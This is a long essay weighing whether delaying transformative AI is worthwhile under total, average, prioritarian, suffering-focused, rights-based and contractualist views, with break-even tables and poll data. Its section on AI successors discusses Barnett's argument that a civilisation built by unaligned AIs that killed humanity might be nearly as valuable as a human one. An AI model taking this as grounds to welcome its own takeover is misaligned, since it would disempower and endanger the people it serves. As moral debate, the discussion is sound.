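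Extinction is probably the easiest long-term effect to predict, because it is permanent. However, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, or a civilisation from elsewhere could settle the galaxies humans might have reached. Bostrom acknowledges that the larger the region of space, the less certain it is that it would stay empty without humans. These possibilities reduce the loss from extinction only if the newcomers' lives count, and a measure of human well-being excludes them.

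A delay might not lower the risk at all. Suppose a year's delay will either remove one percentage point of transition risk or, by passing the lead to less careful developers, add one. With a threshold of 0.08 points, the delay is worthwhile if the probability that it lowers the risk is above 54%. On the total view, the case against a delay that makes the transition more dangerous is just as strong as the case for one that makes it safer.

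The objection that tiny probabilities of enormous benefits shouldn't decide anything has less force here than it does against spending a fortune to reduce extinction risk by one part in a trillion. A change of half a percentage point is not tiny, and the threshold is nearly the same for a future of 10,000 years on Earth as for one that fills the galaxies.

### AI successors

An AI that killed everyone might go on to build its own civilisation, whereas an asteroid that did so would leave an empty planet. Barnett, who is sceptical of slowing AI down, argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that this weakens the usual case for delay. If AI systems can have good lives, then on the total view a universe full of happy machines is as good as one full of equally happy humans. He thinks a long delay is clearly good only if the survival of the human species matters for its own sake.

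Barnett's argument depends on whether AI systems that do not share human goals would be conscious, or would at least have preferences that matter morally. He thinks this is quite likely. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may arise easily in complex minds. An AI with strange goals could still be conscious. It might take satisfaction in making paperclips, much as a person can take real satisfaction in owning a luxury watch.

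Barnett also doubts that humans would use the universe especially well. Few people want to create as many happy beings as possible, and many would rather leave nature alone. He expects humans who control advanced AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves. AI systems that learn from human writing would probably pick up many human ideas about what is valuable, and some might care more about the general good than people do.

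Critics reply that most of the value in a vast future would come from people who deliberately create good lives, even if they were a small minority. Computing power used for this purpose could produce far more well-being than the same amount produces as a by-product of ordinary business. Some humans already have this aim, and more might adopt it after long reflection. They could also buy resources cheaply from people who mainly want status or land on Earth. Nobody knows whether an AI that seized power would have a similar aim.

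Barnett replies that this uncertainty includes the possibility that AI systems might turn out to be better than humans by utilitarian standards. He also points out that every generation dies and is followed by one with somewhat different values. But children inherit much more from their parents than an AI is likely to inherit from the humans it has killed, and anyone who shares the aims of at least some humans has some reason to expect a better result from human control. These are reasons to value an AI civilisation less than a human one, though perhaps not at zero.

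The disagreement can be put into the model. Let a be the value of a future under AI successors as a fraction of the value of a successful human future. An AI takeover then destroys only 1 − a of the future's value, while other catastrophes still destroy all of it. The break-even is approximately

r* = h × (1 − p + ap) / (1 − a)

| Value of an AI successor future compared with a human one | Break-even at 20% transition risk and 0.1% background risk |
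|---|---|
| Worthless | 0.08 points |
| Half as good | 0.18 points |
| 90% as good | 1.0 points |
| 99% as good | 10 points |
| Equally good or better | No fall in risk is enough |

Someone who is unsure of a should use its average value. For example, a person who thinks AI successors are equally likely to be worthless or as good as humans would set a at 0.5 and need only 0.18 points. Barnett's argument therefore does little to weaken the case for delay unless AI successors would be, on average, almost as good as humans. If they would be, a supporter of the total view's only reason to delay AI to prevent a takeover is the harm it would do to people alive at the time.

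A measure of human well-being sets a at zero by definition. Under this measure, a universe full of happy machines is no better than an empty one, so the break-even returns to 0.08 points. This doesn't refute Barnett, because the measure excludes the lives his argument is about. Someone who uses it to recommend a delay should either defend that exclusion or say that the result only addresses what is good for humans. The measure also needs a rule for simulated human minds, but the choice of rule hardly affects the break-even, because counting such minds would increase the losses from a delay and from a catastrophe in the same proportion.

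### Average and critical-level views

Some people care about the well-being of future generations but do not think that a larger population is better in itself. On the average view, the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being among everyone who ever lives. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with lives worth 100 WELLBYs on average. Suppose also that a successful transition would lead to a trillion more lives worth 400 WELLBYs each over the next 10,000 years. Extinction would leave the average at 100, while survival would raise it to about 373.

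A one-year delay that prevented 100 million of those later lives would lower the average by only about 0.002, equivalent to less than a thousandth of a percentage point of risk. The threshold stays at about 0.08 points, and background risk again accounts for nearly all of it. But if future lives are worse than past ones, the average view would count the absence of future generations as an improvement, even if all of them would have been glad to be alive. A life worth 80 WELLBYs, for example, is good for the person who lives it but would pull down an average of 100.

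On a critical-level view, adding a person makes the world better only if their lifetime well-being is above a fixed level. If the level is 100 WELLBYs, a life worth 400 adds 300 to the total, and a life worth 80 subtracts 20. When future lives are well above the critical level, the value lost in a catastrophe and the value lost from a one-year delay shrink in the same proportion, so the break-even remains close to 0.08 points. When future lives are only just above the level, later generations add little, and the calculation depends mostly on the deaths of people alive today. When future lives are below the level, a longer future makes the world worse, and preventing extinction is good only for the sake of people who already exist.

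## Giving extra weight to the worst off and to suffering

The total and average views give a gain in well-being the same weight whoever receives it. Prioritarianism gives a benefit more weight the worse off the recipient is. A year's delay harms some people far more than others, so this can change whether the delay is worthwhile. Whether the extra weight favours speed or delay depends on who counts as badly off.

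### How priority works

The legal scholar Adler gives the usual formula, which adjusts each person's lifetime well-being before adding everyone together:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

Each w is one person's lifetime well-being, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. If g is the square root, raising one person from 1 to 4 adds as much to W as raising another from 9 to 16, even though the first person gains three points and the second gains seven. A large enough benefit to the well off can still outweigh a small benefit to the worse off.

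Prioritarians do not have to care about equality. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) imagines a world where some people see well and others are partly blind. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that it would be better in one way if everyone went completely blind, but a prioritarian would see nothing good in that. Parfit compares the badly off to mountaineers who struggle to breathe at high altitude, and who would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. If AI made the rich richer and left the poor as they were, an egalitarian would see something bad in the result, while a prioritarian would consider it a small improvement.

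Giving priority to the worse off is also different from recognizing the diminishing value of money. A hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and any view that adds up well-being already counts this. Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so the money would help them as much as it would help a poor person. A prioritarian would still give it to the poor person.

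### The case for an earlier launch

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch than his other models do. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from a success. People who are old or very ill may also die before a launch becomes safer. If an immediate launch carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a patient with a 30% chance of dying within a year has an 80% chance of surviving it. If the launch comes a year later, her chance is at most 70%, even if safety work has removed all the risk.

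Misery has a weaker effect than illness. With 3% discounting and a 20% transition risk, under the earlier one-year rule, a delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1.5 percentage points when life after the transition is twice as good as now, and by 2.7 points when it is ten times as good. The first figure could describe a comfortable person, and the second a very unhappy person with the same chance of dying. Without discounting, the difference between the two figures almost disappears.

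### An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old

Death rates show how sharply interests differ by age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the chance of dying within a year as 4.6% for an 80-year-old American and 0.07% for a 20-year-old. The table applies the rule for existing people to these rates. The last column assumes that a year of waiting removes 5% of the transition risk, the middle estimate for safety progress.

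| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Average years left at today's death rates | Break-even at 20% transition risk | Transition risk above which the year is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 59.7 | None needed | Any |
| 50 | 0.39% | 32.0 | 0.2 points | 6% |
| 65 | 1.3% | 19.7 | 0.9 points | 19% |
| 80 | 4.6% | 9.4 | 3.6 points | 47% |

The 20-year-old needs no fall in risk to justify waiting a year, because her death rate is already the one Bostrom assumes AI would achieve for everyone. In this model, she loses nothing by waiting and is guaranteed that year. She would still want the launch to come before she grows old. If she discounts later years at 3% and expects life after the transition to be twice as good, she needs a fall of 0.9 points, and the 80-year-old needs 4.6.

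If the risk is 20%, a one-year delay lowers it by one percentage point under the middle estimate. Americans younger than about 66 would then gain from the delay, and older ones would lose. Prioritarians have to decide whose interests deserve the extra weight.

### Who counts as worse off

Bostrom considers several ways in which the length of a life could make someone better or worse off. We can see how much the choice of measure matters in a world with one 20-year-old, one 80-year-old and a transition risk of 20%. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their years on the chosen measure, so someone with half as many years counts twice as much.

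| Who counts as worse off | Weight of the 80-year-old compared with the 20-year-old | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1.8 points |
| Whoever has fewer years left | 6.4 | 3.1 points |
| Whoever has lived fewer years | 0.25 | 0.7 points |
| Whoever will have the shorter life in total | 0.9 | 1.7 points |
| Only people who have not reached 70 | 0 | None needed |

Giving priority to the worst off favours speed if they are the old, who have the fewest years left, and delay if they are the young, who have lived the fewest years. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to count years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less so far.

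Those two are equally badly off when measured by total lifespan, which Bostrom finds a more plausible measure. He argues that it also favours developing AI sooner in rich countries. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, young people will benefit from decades of medical progress, and the people with the shortest total lives will be those who are now around 80. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die.

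Current death rates give the opposite result. According to figures from Arias and colleagues, the 20-year-old can expect to live to 79.7 and the 80-year-old to 89.4, because the older person has already survived the dangers that kill others early. The older person would become the worse off of the two only if medical progress without transformative AI added about ten years to the younger person's life, or about 1.6 years per decade for 60 years. This is possible but far from certain. Even then the weights would be nearly equal, so total lifespan gives little support to either speed or delay.

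### Fair innings and a full life

Many people think a young patient has a stronger claim to treatment than an old one. Bioethicists call this the "fair innings" view, after a batter's turn in cricket. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the feeling behind it as a sense that everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan of perhaps 70 years, that those who die sooner have been cheated, and that those who live longer are on borrowed time.

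In *Fair innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) consider whether to give a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old a drug that would add ten healthy years to either one's life. The benefits are equal, but without the drug the 20-year-old would have a much shorter life. They prove that a prioritarian formula based on lifetime well-being favours the younger person in such cases. Standard cost-benefit analysis has no such rule. In their simulation with American incomes and death rates, moderate priority for the worse off favoured saving the young but made income irrelevant. The formula gives more weight to benefits for a poor person, but a richer person gains more well-being from surviving, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

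If an AI catastrophe killed a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old, the 20-year-old would have had 60 fewer years of life, so the young would be its worst-off victims. This is a difficulty for Bostrom's claim that giving priority to the worst off favours developing AI sooner.

Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which living beyond about 70 adds little to how well a life has gone. This would make long delays much easier to justify. A 20-year-old American has a 79% chance of reaching 70 at today's death rates, and successful AI would raise that to about 96%. If reaching 70 were all that mattered to her, she should therefore prefer no AI at all to an immediate launch with a risk above about 18%. In Bostrom's simplest model, where every year of life counts up to age 1,400, that limit was 97%.

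He rejects the full-cup view because he thinks people confuse age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with it. If AI restored an 80-year-old's health and her friends could expect to live as long as she did, her next decade might be as valuable as any other. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

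These are good reasons to think later years have value, but they do not refute the fair-innings view, which concerns who has the stronger claim. An 85-year-old can love her life and still think that a 20-year-old should come first. *Why the fair innings argument is not persuasive* (Rivlin, 2000) rejects the view as a basis for rationing health care by age. Choosing a launch date also differs from choosing who gets a drug, because everyone has to live with the same date. Bostrom notes that a fair innings could grow longer. If people normally lived to 500, someone who died at 80 would have had far less than a normal share.

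### Whether the poor would share the gains

Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left even though they are younger on average, so they have less time to wait for AI. But the claim that they should want it sooner assumes that it would help them, and new treatments may reach them slowly, for the reasons given earlier, or not at all.

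Moderate doubt about whether the poor would share AI's gains has little effect on how much a one-year delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose a poor man has a 1% chance of dying each year and 40 years left, and the transition risk is 20%. If a successful transition would certainly give him 1,400 years, the delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. If he has only an even chance of sharing the gains, the figure is still about 0.7, because he would lose less from either a delay or a catastrophe. With one chance in ten, it is about 0.5. With one chance in a hundred, he should prefer to wait even if the risk does not fall, because he would gain little from AI and still face the transition risk.

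Some people expect worse than neglect, like the critic of Bostrom's paper who feared permanent servitude. Another reader replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did all work better than humans, and that even selfish people might help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. The critic's side answered that rulers have often wanted to feel superior as well as to profit, and that some would be cruel. The outcome depends on who controls the technology, which nobody can settle by studying medicine or economic growth. A delay would therefore help the poor most if governments used it to spread that control more widely.

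### Prospects or outcomes

Priority for the worst off can apply to people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, or to how their lives actually turn out. Parfit gives an example in which everyone shares the same fate, as they might with AI. There is an equal chance that Tom and Ted are both badly off, at level 10, or both well off, at level 80. One act would raise them to 20 if they are badly off, and another would raise them to 91 if they are well off. The second act gives each man the better prospect, an expected gain of 5.5 instead of 5. Parfit still favours the first, because its benefits would come when they need them most.

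Critics find it strange to choose an act that gives everyone a worse prospect. Parfit replies that a worse prospect for everyone need not mean a worse result for everyone, and that the other act would fail to help the people who turn out to be badly off.

Suppose that, in the imaginary world with one 20-year-old and one 80-year-old, success gives each exactly 1,400 more years, and an extra year counts half as much for a person with twice as long a life. If priority applies to prospects, the break-even is 1.8 points, the same as without any priority. With an immediate launch, the two can expect total lives of 1,140 and 1,200 years, so neither is much worse off than the other. If priority applies to outcomes, the break-even falls to 1.4 points, because preventing a catastrophe spares the younger person the worst life in the example, one that ends at 20.

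Giving extra weight to the worse off has less effect if future generations count too. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* argues that its conclusion holds even with this extra weight, and the calculation here is consistent with this. Suppose later people are so well off that each of their life-years counts only a tenth as much as one today. In the earlier example of a population that lasts another 10,000 years on Earth, delaying medical advances would then add about 0.01 points to the threshold instead of 0.001.

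### Views that focus on suffering

Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On the strictest version, only suffering matters. Moderate versions also count happiness, but might hold that a year of agony outweighs ten or a hundred happy years.

On the strict version, a one-year delay has two main effects. It prolongs the suffering that AI would have ended, and it makes some futures more likely than others. If s is the suffering prolonged, r the fall in transition risk, F the suffering expected after a failed transition, and G the suffering expected after a successful one, the delay reduces total suffering when

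r × (F − G) > s

If successful futures would contain more suffering than failed ones, the left side is negative, and making the transition safer makes things worse.

Suppose 100 million people are in severe pain at any time and the transition would end it. A year's delay then adds 0.1 billion years of pain. Suppose also that a failed transition usually kills everyone but has a 1% chance of leaving 8 billion people in torment for 1,000 years, which is 80 billion expected years of pain. If successful futures contained no suffering, the delay would break even if it lowered the risk of failure by about 0.13 percentage points. But if 10 billion people lived for 10,000 years after a success and one in a thousand was in severe pain at any time, that future would contain 100 billion years of pain, more than the 80 billion expected from a failure. A delay that lowered the risk of failure would then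 increase expected suffering.

Someone who accepts the second set of numbers still doesn't have to oppose a delay. If the extra year also let people reduce the pain in successful futures by 1%, it would prevent about 0.8 billion expected years of pain, more than the delay would otherwise add. On these views, how the worst off fare in a successful future can matter more than the chance of extinction.

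The value of a delay also depends on how AI fails. Critics of Bostrom's paper pointed out that technology able to repair any injury could also keep a victim alive to suffer. One of them thinks that mass servitude is a typical result when developers nearly succeed in making AI safe. If so, a year of partial progress on safety could mean that people survive in misery in some cases where everyone would otherwise have died. Safety work that lowered the risk of extinction but not the risk of survival in misery would be harmful on a strict suffering-focused view.

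This conclusion is harder to reach on moderate views. If 5% of the life-years in a successful future were miserable and the other 95% were just as intensely happy, that future would be good on balance unless a year of misery outweighed more than 19 happy years.

### The asymmetry

Many people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who would live in constant agony, but do not think a couple has a duty to conceive a child who would be happy. The asymmetry is the general view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. One defence is that people who never exist have no complaint, whereas a miserable person can complain of having been created. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper similarly argued that creating new happy people is not obviously the altruistic choice while others are suffering.

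Applied to AI, the asymmetry counts the happiness of existing people and the misery of future people, but not happy future lives. If all 8.2 billion people alive today lived another 1,400 years, they would have about 11,500 billion good years. If later generations lived 100,000 billion years in total, and 5% of those years belonged to people whose lives were miserable on balance, that misery would cancel almost half the value of success. At a 20% risk of extinction, the break-even reduction in risk for a one-year delay would rise from about 0.5 percentage points, when only existing people count, to about 0.9. If the miserable share were above about 11%, survival would count as worse than extinction, and no reduction in extinction risk would justify the delay.

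If nothing could make up for future misery, it would be better for humanity to die out painlessly, even if nearly everyone who would have lived would have been glad to be alive. Most people reject that conclusion, and many see it as a reason to reject the asymmetry or a strict focus on suffering. A defender can answer that happy lives might offset miserable ones without being a reason to create people. That version avoids the conclusion in this example, because the happy lives far outnumber the miserable ones, but it gives up the claim that future happiness has no weight.

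## Rights, consent and imposed risk

Utilitarians, prioritarians and people who focus on suffering disagree about which gains and losses matter most, but they all add them up across people. Some moral views reject this and hold that people have rights that a larger benefit to others does not cancel. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor to get organs for five dying patients. On such a view, a favourable total does not by itself permit anyone to launch a dangerous AI.

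### Killing and letting die

Most people think it would be much worse for a surgeon to kill a visitor for his organs than to let five patients who need them die. Similarly, a developer who launches a dangerous AI system may kill people, while one who delays it only fails to save people dying of disease. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die therefore has a reason to prefer delay even if both choices lead to the same expected number of deaths.

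If all deaths count equally, the break-even risk reduction is about 0.75 percentage points. It falls to just under 0.4 points if a death caused by AI counts twice as much as one that AI could have prevented, and to below 0.1 points if it counts ten times as much.

This reasoning fits a company deciding what to do with its own system, but it less clearly fits a government that forbids others to build a possible cure. A passer-by who ignores a drowning man lets him die, but a police officer who stops a bystander from throwing him a rope seems to do something closer to killing, because the man would have lived if the officer had stayed away. If a ban on AI is like that, the extra weight applies to deaths on both sides, and the threshold returns to 0.75 points.

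Supporters of a ban can answer that this rope might kill everyone on the beach, and stopping one person from endangering others is one of the main reasons to have police. Drug regulators also keep untested medicines from dying patients, who would mostly be risking only their own lives, yet few people call the regulators killers. The officer is a good comparison for a government that blocks a system after tests have shown it to be safe, but a poor one while the danger is high and the cure is still unproven.

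In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Aaronson argues that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were protecting the world, but increased the use of fossil fuels by making nuclear plants slow and expensive to build. The example shows that blocking a technology can do serious harm that its opponents never see. Aaronson also points out that nobody gave earlier inventors permission to release the printing press or the car, and asks what right anyone has to take AI away now. The printing press is a weaker precedent, since it could not have killed everyone.

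### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride with two close family members. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a new model. He notes that nobody knows the probability of disaster in the AI case, that the possible gains and losses are both far larger, and that the driver asks the passengers first, while the company does not ask the people it puts at risk. He thinks all three differences strengthen the company's duty to hold back.

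The example is persuasive even without appealing to rights or consent. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death reduces life expectancy by almost five months in return for five minutes, so a person who cares only about life expectancy would also refuse.

The taxi case is a better test if one passenger is having a heart attack and has a 5% chance of dying if the taxi waits for the bridge, but will survive if it jumps safely. Jumping then leads to fewer expected deaths than waiting (0.04 rather than 0.05), but the healthy passenger would be risking death only for the sick one's benefit. Many people would take that risk for a relative. If the passengers were strangers and the healthy one refused, a driver who jumped anyway would seem to wrong that person, even if everyone survived.

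### The Faust parameter

Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk a person would tolerate from continued AI development.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2% was the risk he would accept, though some readers had taken it as a forecast. Separately, he forecast a chance of around 2% that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a chance at least as high that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He wrote this in early 2023, when chatbots were much weaker.

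Häggström says the highest risk he would accept is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages, but he does not give a figure. He says developers should have to show that a system is safe before they deploy it. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he does not treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers dispute how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

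He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk at 2% over 35 releases would limit the risk from each to about 0.06%.

The risks may overlap, though. If the danger depends mainly on one unknown fact, such as whether current safety methods work on far more capable systems, 35 releases would carry less total risk than the simple calculation implies. A one-year delay can still lower the total risk if companies release fewer and safer models during it, but leaves that risk unchanged if it only moves the same releases to later dates.

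### Why consent is difficult

Doctors used to decide what was best for their patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, 20th-century medicine adopted the principle that patients should be in charge of their own care. The rule for research is stricter. After the Nazi experiments, the Nuremberg Code made the voluntary consent of every human subject essential.

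People can die because of this rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, researchers may be unable to develop a drug that would help many people because nobody will volunteer to test it. Medicine therefore already accepts some delay in finding cures rather than experiment on people against their will. Someone who supports that rule has a reason to object when a company exposes everyone to a risk of death in the hope of curing disease.

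But individual consent cannot work for AI as it does for a drug trial, where people who refuse do not take part. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who had refused the risk. Requiring everyone's consent would give each of 8.2 billion people a veto over the project. Häggström accepts that such a rule would end most large engineering projects and the progress they bring. Any weaker rule, however, would expose some people to a risk they did not accept.

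If everyone whom a policy might harm could veto it, a government could neither allow transformative AI nor forbid it. A woman dying of cancer, for example, has not consented to a ban on the technology that might save her. Supporters of delay can reply that the ban does not give her cancer, while a launch would create a new danger. That reply relies on the difference between killing and letting die, so the argument from consent needs that distinction too.

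### Collective consent

Häggström wants the public to decide together instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and calls the omission elitist.

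No institution can hold such a vote, and children, who have the most years to lose, could not take part. A yes-or-no vote on a finished plan would also give people no say in who controls the technology or how its benefits are shared. It is also doubtful that a majority can consent on behalf of a minority. Democracies expose people who voted against a road or a power station to small risks from it, but they do not normally let 60% of voters accept a one-in-ten chance of death for the other 40%.

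The first atomic bomb test is one precedent for taking such a risk without asking the people exposed to it. The physicists who built the bomb considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged this very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead with the test in July 1945 without knowing, as physicists now do, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

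A one-year delay could give governments time to debate AI and seek public agreement. For someone who thinks consent is important, this would be a benefit even if the transition became no safer, but only if governments used the year that way.

### A patient's choice and a choice for billions

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the heart patient decides only for themselves. Whether to operate depends largely on the patient's tolerance for risk and hopes for life afterwards, and the patient both takes the risk and receives the benefit.

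Launching transformative AI would impose a risk on everyone at once, from people who are dying to healthy children, and many of them have not agreed to it. The developers also expect to make a great deal of money. One critic in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper objected that it treats the wishes of the people affected as irrelevant and lets a planner choose the launch date.

A defender of the comparison can reply that everyone has a fatal condition, because everyone ages, and that AI cannot launch on a different date for each person. Both points are true, so somebody will have to choose for others, as parents do for a child who needs surgery. But a good parent chooses what is best for that child, and by that standard healthy people can usually wait for a safer launch.

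Doctors deciding for an unconscious patient try to work out what the patient would have wanted. An advocate of a fast launch might similarly claim that people would want it if they understood their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects a version that offers people very long lives at a high risk of killing everyone. The surgery comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks waiting is safe, but it does not establish who may decide.

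### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, best known in the form developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is another way to choose for many people without adding up their gains. It holds that an act is wrong if every set of rules allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In Scanlon's example, a technician is trapped and in great pain at a television station during a World Cup match, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. No viewer's objection to the interruption is nearly as strong as his objection to being left in pain, so the station should rescue him however many people are watching.

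Contractualists disagree about whether to judge these objections by people's prospects beforehand or by how their lives turn out. In the following example, the transition risk is 20%, and waiting a year lowers it to 19%. An elderly patient has a 30% chance of dying during that year, and a healthy child has almost none.

| Person | Chance of surviving a launch now | Chance of surviving if the launch is a year later | Change |
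|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly patient | 80% | 57% | −23 points |
| Healthy child | 80% | 81% | +1 point |

Judged by each person's prospects, the patient's objection to the delay is much stronger than the child's objection to an immediate launch. If survival is worth the same to both, the objections are equal only if the year lowers the risk by about 14 percentage points. The break-even point under this version of contractualism therefore depends on who is worst placed to wait. If a patient would certainly die during the year and AI could save her in time, no reduction in risk would justify the delay, however many children it protected, because this view doesn't add up different people's objections.

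Few people would accept that result. One reply is that the patient's objection is unreasonable because, like the sick passenger in the taxi, she is asking everyone else to face a greater danger of being killed for her sake. This reply seems plausible, but it makes the threshold depend on how much worse it is to kill than to let die.

Judging by outcomes gives more weight to the child's possible death. If the launch fails, the child dies after only a few years of life, and the low probability of failure does not weaken the child's objection. An elderly person who dies while waiting has at least had a long life. The child's objection therefore seems stronger, but a launch next year could also fail, and the child would then have almost the same objection. A contractualist who considers only the strongest possible objection therefore has little basis for choosing between this year and next.

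The answer is clearer once we account for how likely each objection is. The child has about a 1% chance of dying in a launch now but surviving one next year. The patient has a 24% chance of dying while waiting but surviving a launch now. With millions of such patients, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will have this objection, so judging by outcomes can also support speed.

Many contractualists let the number of people matter when those people would lose something of similar importance. A dying patient and a child in a catastrophe would both lose their lives, so this form of contractualism counts the people on each side. It again gives a threshold of about 0.5 points when only existing people count and the risk is 20%. It would ignore the income that people lose during a delay, because nobody's objection to becoming rich a year late is as strong as an objection to dying.

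### What people say they want

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults said AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The figures come from the poll behind AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), in which about eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

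CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely. More wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, so they might oppose a pause that gave up the American lead.

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans said there was a high risk of human extinction as AI grows (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Although 57% called AI bad for society, 50% said it was good for them personally. People can therefore use AI without approving of how it is developing, so its popularity is weak evidence of consent.

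Earlier polls also favoured caution, but their wording made this answer easy to give. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred speed despite possible errors. The question set speed against mistakes and did not mention cures. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 63% said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence.

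The young have the most to gain from waiting, and in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more worried about AI than people over 60. But in the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred the slower approach, compared with 74% of Generation Z. Age probably also affects these answers in other ways, such as through worries about jobs. Bostrom adds that stated preferences may differ from personal interests because people disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about their grandchildren, misjudge what is good for them, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

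None of these questions offered people a longer life in return for a stated risk of extinction, so the answers do not show how much risk they would accept. A poll also cannot measure how much safer a one-year delay would make the transition. The results do suggest that AI companies lack the American public's consent to the current pace of AI development, but they do not measure the views of the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States.

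### Limits instead of break-even points

Several of these views set a maximum acceptable level of risk, which is different from a break-even risk reduction. Someone who accepts no launch above a 2% risk must oppose one at 20%, even if waiting another year would not make it any safer. Below 2%, a launch is permissible, although waiting longer might still be wise. A demand for consent works similarly, except that a vote determines whether a launch is permissible.

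The limit on the risk people may impose on others cannot be zero, because that would forbid almost everything. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

A low limit can require a very long wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, it takes about 45 years to reach 2%. At today's death rate, 2.8 billion people would die in that time, compared with 1.6 billion expected deaths from an immediate launch. If AI could have saved most of them, the limit would lead to more deaths than it prevented. A defender of the limit can reply that deaths from disease are not killings, but in this example that justifies the wait only if being killed by AI counts as roughly twice as bad as dying of a disease that AI could have cured.

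## Comparing the thresholds and deciding between views

Most views give a break-even point, but a fixed limit on acceptable risk does not. The table lists the main results from "Counting only people who already exist", "Social welfare calculations in economics", "Counting everyone who could ever live" and the two sections on priority and rights. Unless noted, the results assume a transition risk of 20%, an annual death rate of 0.75% and, for views that count future generations, a background risk of 0.1% a year.

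| View | Main assumption | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | Plain count of deaths | 0.75 points |
| Existing people only | Life expectancy, with 1,400 years after a success | 0.5 points |
| Existing people only | The same, with 3% discounting | None needed |
| Existing people only | 3% discounting, life afterwards twice as good | 1.5 points |
| Existing people only | The same, with diminishing returns from extra years | 0.4 points |
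| Economic welfare, 3% discounting | Logarithmic utility | 1.1 points |
| Economic welfare, 3% discounting | Extra consumption loses value faster (θ = 2) | 0.4 points |
| Total view | Background risk of 0.01% a year | 0.008 points |
| Total view | Background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.08 points |
| Total view | Background risk of 1% a year | 0.8 points |
| Total view | AI successors would be as valuable as humans | No fall is enough |
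| Average or critical-level view | Future lives are far better than the average or critical level | 0.08 points |
| Priority for the worst off | They are the people who have lived the fewest years | 0.7 points |
| Priority for the worst off | They are the people with the fewest years left | 3.1 points |
| Asymmetry | 5% of future life-years belong to miserable lives | 0.9 points |
| Only suffering counts | Success would end all suffering | 0.13 points |
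| Only suffering counts | Success would bring more suffering than failure | No fall is enough |
| Killing is worse than letting die | Twice as bad | Just under 0.4 points |
| Contractualism | The strongest single objection decides | 14 points |
| Limit on imposed risk, or a demand for consent | Any | No number |

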